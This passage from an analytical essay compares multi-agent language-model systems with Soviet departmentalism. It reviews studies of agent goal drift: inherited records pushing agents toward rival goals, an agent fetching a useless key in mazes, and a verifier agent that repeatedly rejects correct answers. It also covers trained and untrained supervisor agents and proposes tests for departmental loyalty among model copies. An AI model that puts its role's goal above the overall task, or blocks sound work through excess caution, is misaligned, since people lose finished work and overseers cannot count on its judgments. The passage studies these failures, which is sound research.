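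These results varied a good deal between runs, and each test in the share simulation used only ten. A trial in a simulated hospital emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting. No agent belonged to a department, and the pressure came from messages urging a rival goal or from an earlier record of pursuing one. Still, different records can make identical weights behave as if they had different aims, and this would apply to copies in separate units.

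A single agent with a single goal can also pursue a means that doesn't help it reach that goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the model GPT-OSS-20B in small mazes. When a locked door made a key necessary, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the maze had a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71.4 percent against 75.5), but with about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be chance.

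Keys usually matter in such puzzles, and the agent seems to have moved towards this one out of something like habit, though nobody had told it that keys were its responsibility. If a single agent can pursue a useless sub-goal, then an agent in a department doing the same is poor evidence that the department caused it.

### Five roles on one model

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a divided organisation, a system of five agents that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. A planner splits the question into parts, two searchers look for evidence at the same time, a verifier checks what they find, and a summariser writes the answer. All five appear to be copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with different instructions.

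Shen and colleagues describe drift in such a system as an agent putting its role above the overall task, and they cite March and Simon on how organisations divide a goal into parts. In their example, a verifier repeatedly rejects correct answers from the searchers, which sends them back to search again and can turn a success into a failure. They explain that the verifier gives too much weight to its own goal of passing only answers that are beyond doubt. They also cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, to show that drift can waste effort even when each action looks reasonable by itself.

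The verifier resembles the tractor ministry or the foundry's quality inspectors, but Shen and colleagues show only one example and do not measure how often it happens. The verifier may also reject good work because a small model is bad at recognising correct answers. Two of the papers they cite on false rejections concern the limits of language models at checking their own reasoning. Such rejections would not show that the verifier's aims had diverged, just as an official who turns down sound castings because he can't read the test certificate is incompetent but may still be loyal.

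They also ran the same model as a single agent on the same 6,125 questions, which gives a rough check on how much the division itself mattered. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how far the words overlapped with the correct answer, a measure called F1. The single agent averaged 42.70 and the five-role system 42.49, almost no difference, though the five-role system took about 44% more turns (9.2 per question against 6.4). Specialisation may have brought gains that hid some losses from drift, but these results show no sign that separate roles did serious harm.

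The undivided agent also drifted. In one case its first search identified the actress it needed, but it then ran three more searches on the same film.

Shen and colleagues then added a supervisor, which ran on a somewhat stronger model and reviewed work as it passed from one agent to another. It could let the work through, attach a note for the recipient, or send it back. They tested the supervisor before and after training it.

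| Supervisor | Interventions per question | Agents' turns per question | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.2 | 42.49 |
| Untrained, acting on about a quarter of turns | 3.37 | 13.5 | 41.44 |
| Trained, acting on about a quarter of turns | 2.67 | 10.4 | 46.39 |
| Untrained, acting at every handoff | 10.19 | 24.1 | 35.34 |
| Trained, acting at every handoff | 6.00 | 11.9 | 47.83 |

At its most active, the trained supervisor raised the score by 5.34 points and the untrained one lowered it by 7.14. The untrained supervisor also more than doubled the agents' work, presumably because each rejection produced another handoff for it to review. It made the verifier's supposed mistake on a larger scale. A supervisor is another unit with its own role, and one whose job is to find drift may not serve the whole better than the units it oversees. Gosplan's officials had the same difficulty when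 they cut every request because they assumed it was padded.

In training, Shen and colleagues changed the measure of success to how much the supervisor improved the final answer. They took a half-finished question, tried several interventions at that point, let the agents finish, and compared the final answers with those the agents gave when left alone. The supervisor got no reward for finding faults unless the correction helped. This gets around the difficulty of joint rewards, because comparing the outcome with and without one action isolates that action's effect on the whole. Developers can make this comparison, at least for tasks this short, but Soviet planners could not rerun a year to see how a ministry's decision had harmed the others.

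The average includes some losses. With the trained supervisor at every handoff, the score rose from 38.8 to 56.9 on one set of questions that need several steps, but it fell on two of the three sets of simple questions, from 48.7 to 45.2 and from 46.0 to 43.2. Supervision was probably unnecessary for questions that one search could answer.

A similar supervisor also raised the undivided agent's score by 6.66 points, with fewer than one intervention per question. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because that supervisor could step in at any point, not just at handoffs. Still, supervision did not help the five-role system much more than it helped the undivided agent, so the results don't suggest that division was the main source of drift.

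### Copies with rival targets

None of these experiments gave identical copies rival departmental targets. Menon and colleagues tested one agent at a time, and Shen and colleagues' five agents had different roles in a single task and no separate scores to defend. Most of the results also concern wasted effort within one run, such as repeated searches, needless rejections or money in the wrong shares. A verifier that rejects a good answer in one run may have no tendency to defend verifiers in the next. Soviet departmentalism, by contrast, lasted for decades despite direct orders to stop.

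Better models may make fewer of these mistakes. The five-role system ran on a model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, and the newer models Menon and colleagues tested resisted ordinary pressure that had swayed older ones. Better models could also pursue a departmental target more effectively if their training gave them one.

Researchers could test for departmentalism more directly by putting copies of one model in charge of the tractor plant and the pump factory, with the same 100 tons of metal and a chain of deliveries between them. In one version, each copy would have the goal of maximising total value but would see only its own factory's reports. If the copies sometimes asked for too little metal and sometimes too much, the cause would be partial information. If they consistently favoured their own factories, that would be evidence for the narrow claim that dividing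 tasks and information is enough to divide aims. The researchers would need to check, though, that the copies weren't just correctly reading biased reports.

Telling each copy to maximise its own factory's output would prove much less, because a copy that then competes for metal is doing what its developer asked. A more useful version would train the model in separate departments, scoring it in each on that department's results, and then give every copy the common goal. If copies still favoured their own factories, the cause would be the training rewards, which count as "structure" in the broad sense.

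To measure lasting loyalty, the researchers would then have to move the copies. One copy from the tractor plant could take over the pump factory with its old record, as in Menon and colleagues' reversal test, and another could take it over with no record. If only the copy with the old record kept favouring tractors, the loyalty would come from the record, and the developer could remove it by clearing the files, though any useful knowledge in them would also be lost. If the copy without a record favoured pumps as soon as its instructions placed it there, despite an explicit common goal, the bias would come from the weights, and every new copy would favour whichever department it joined.
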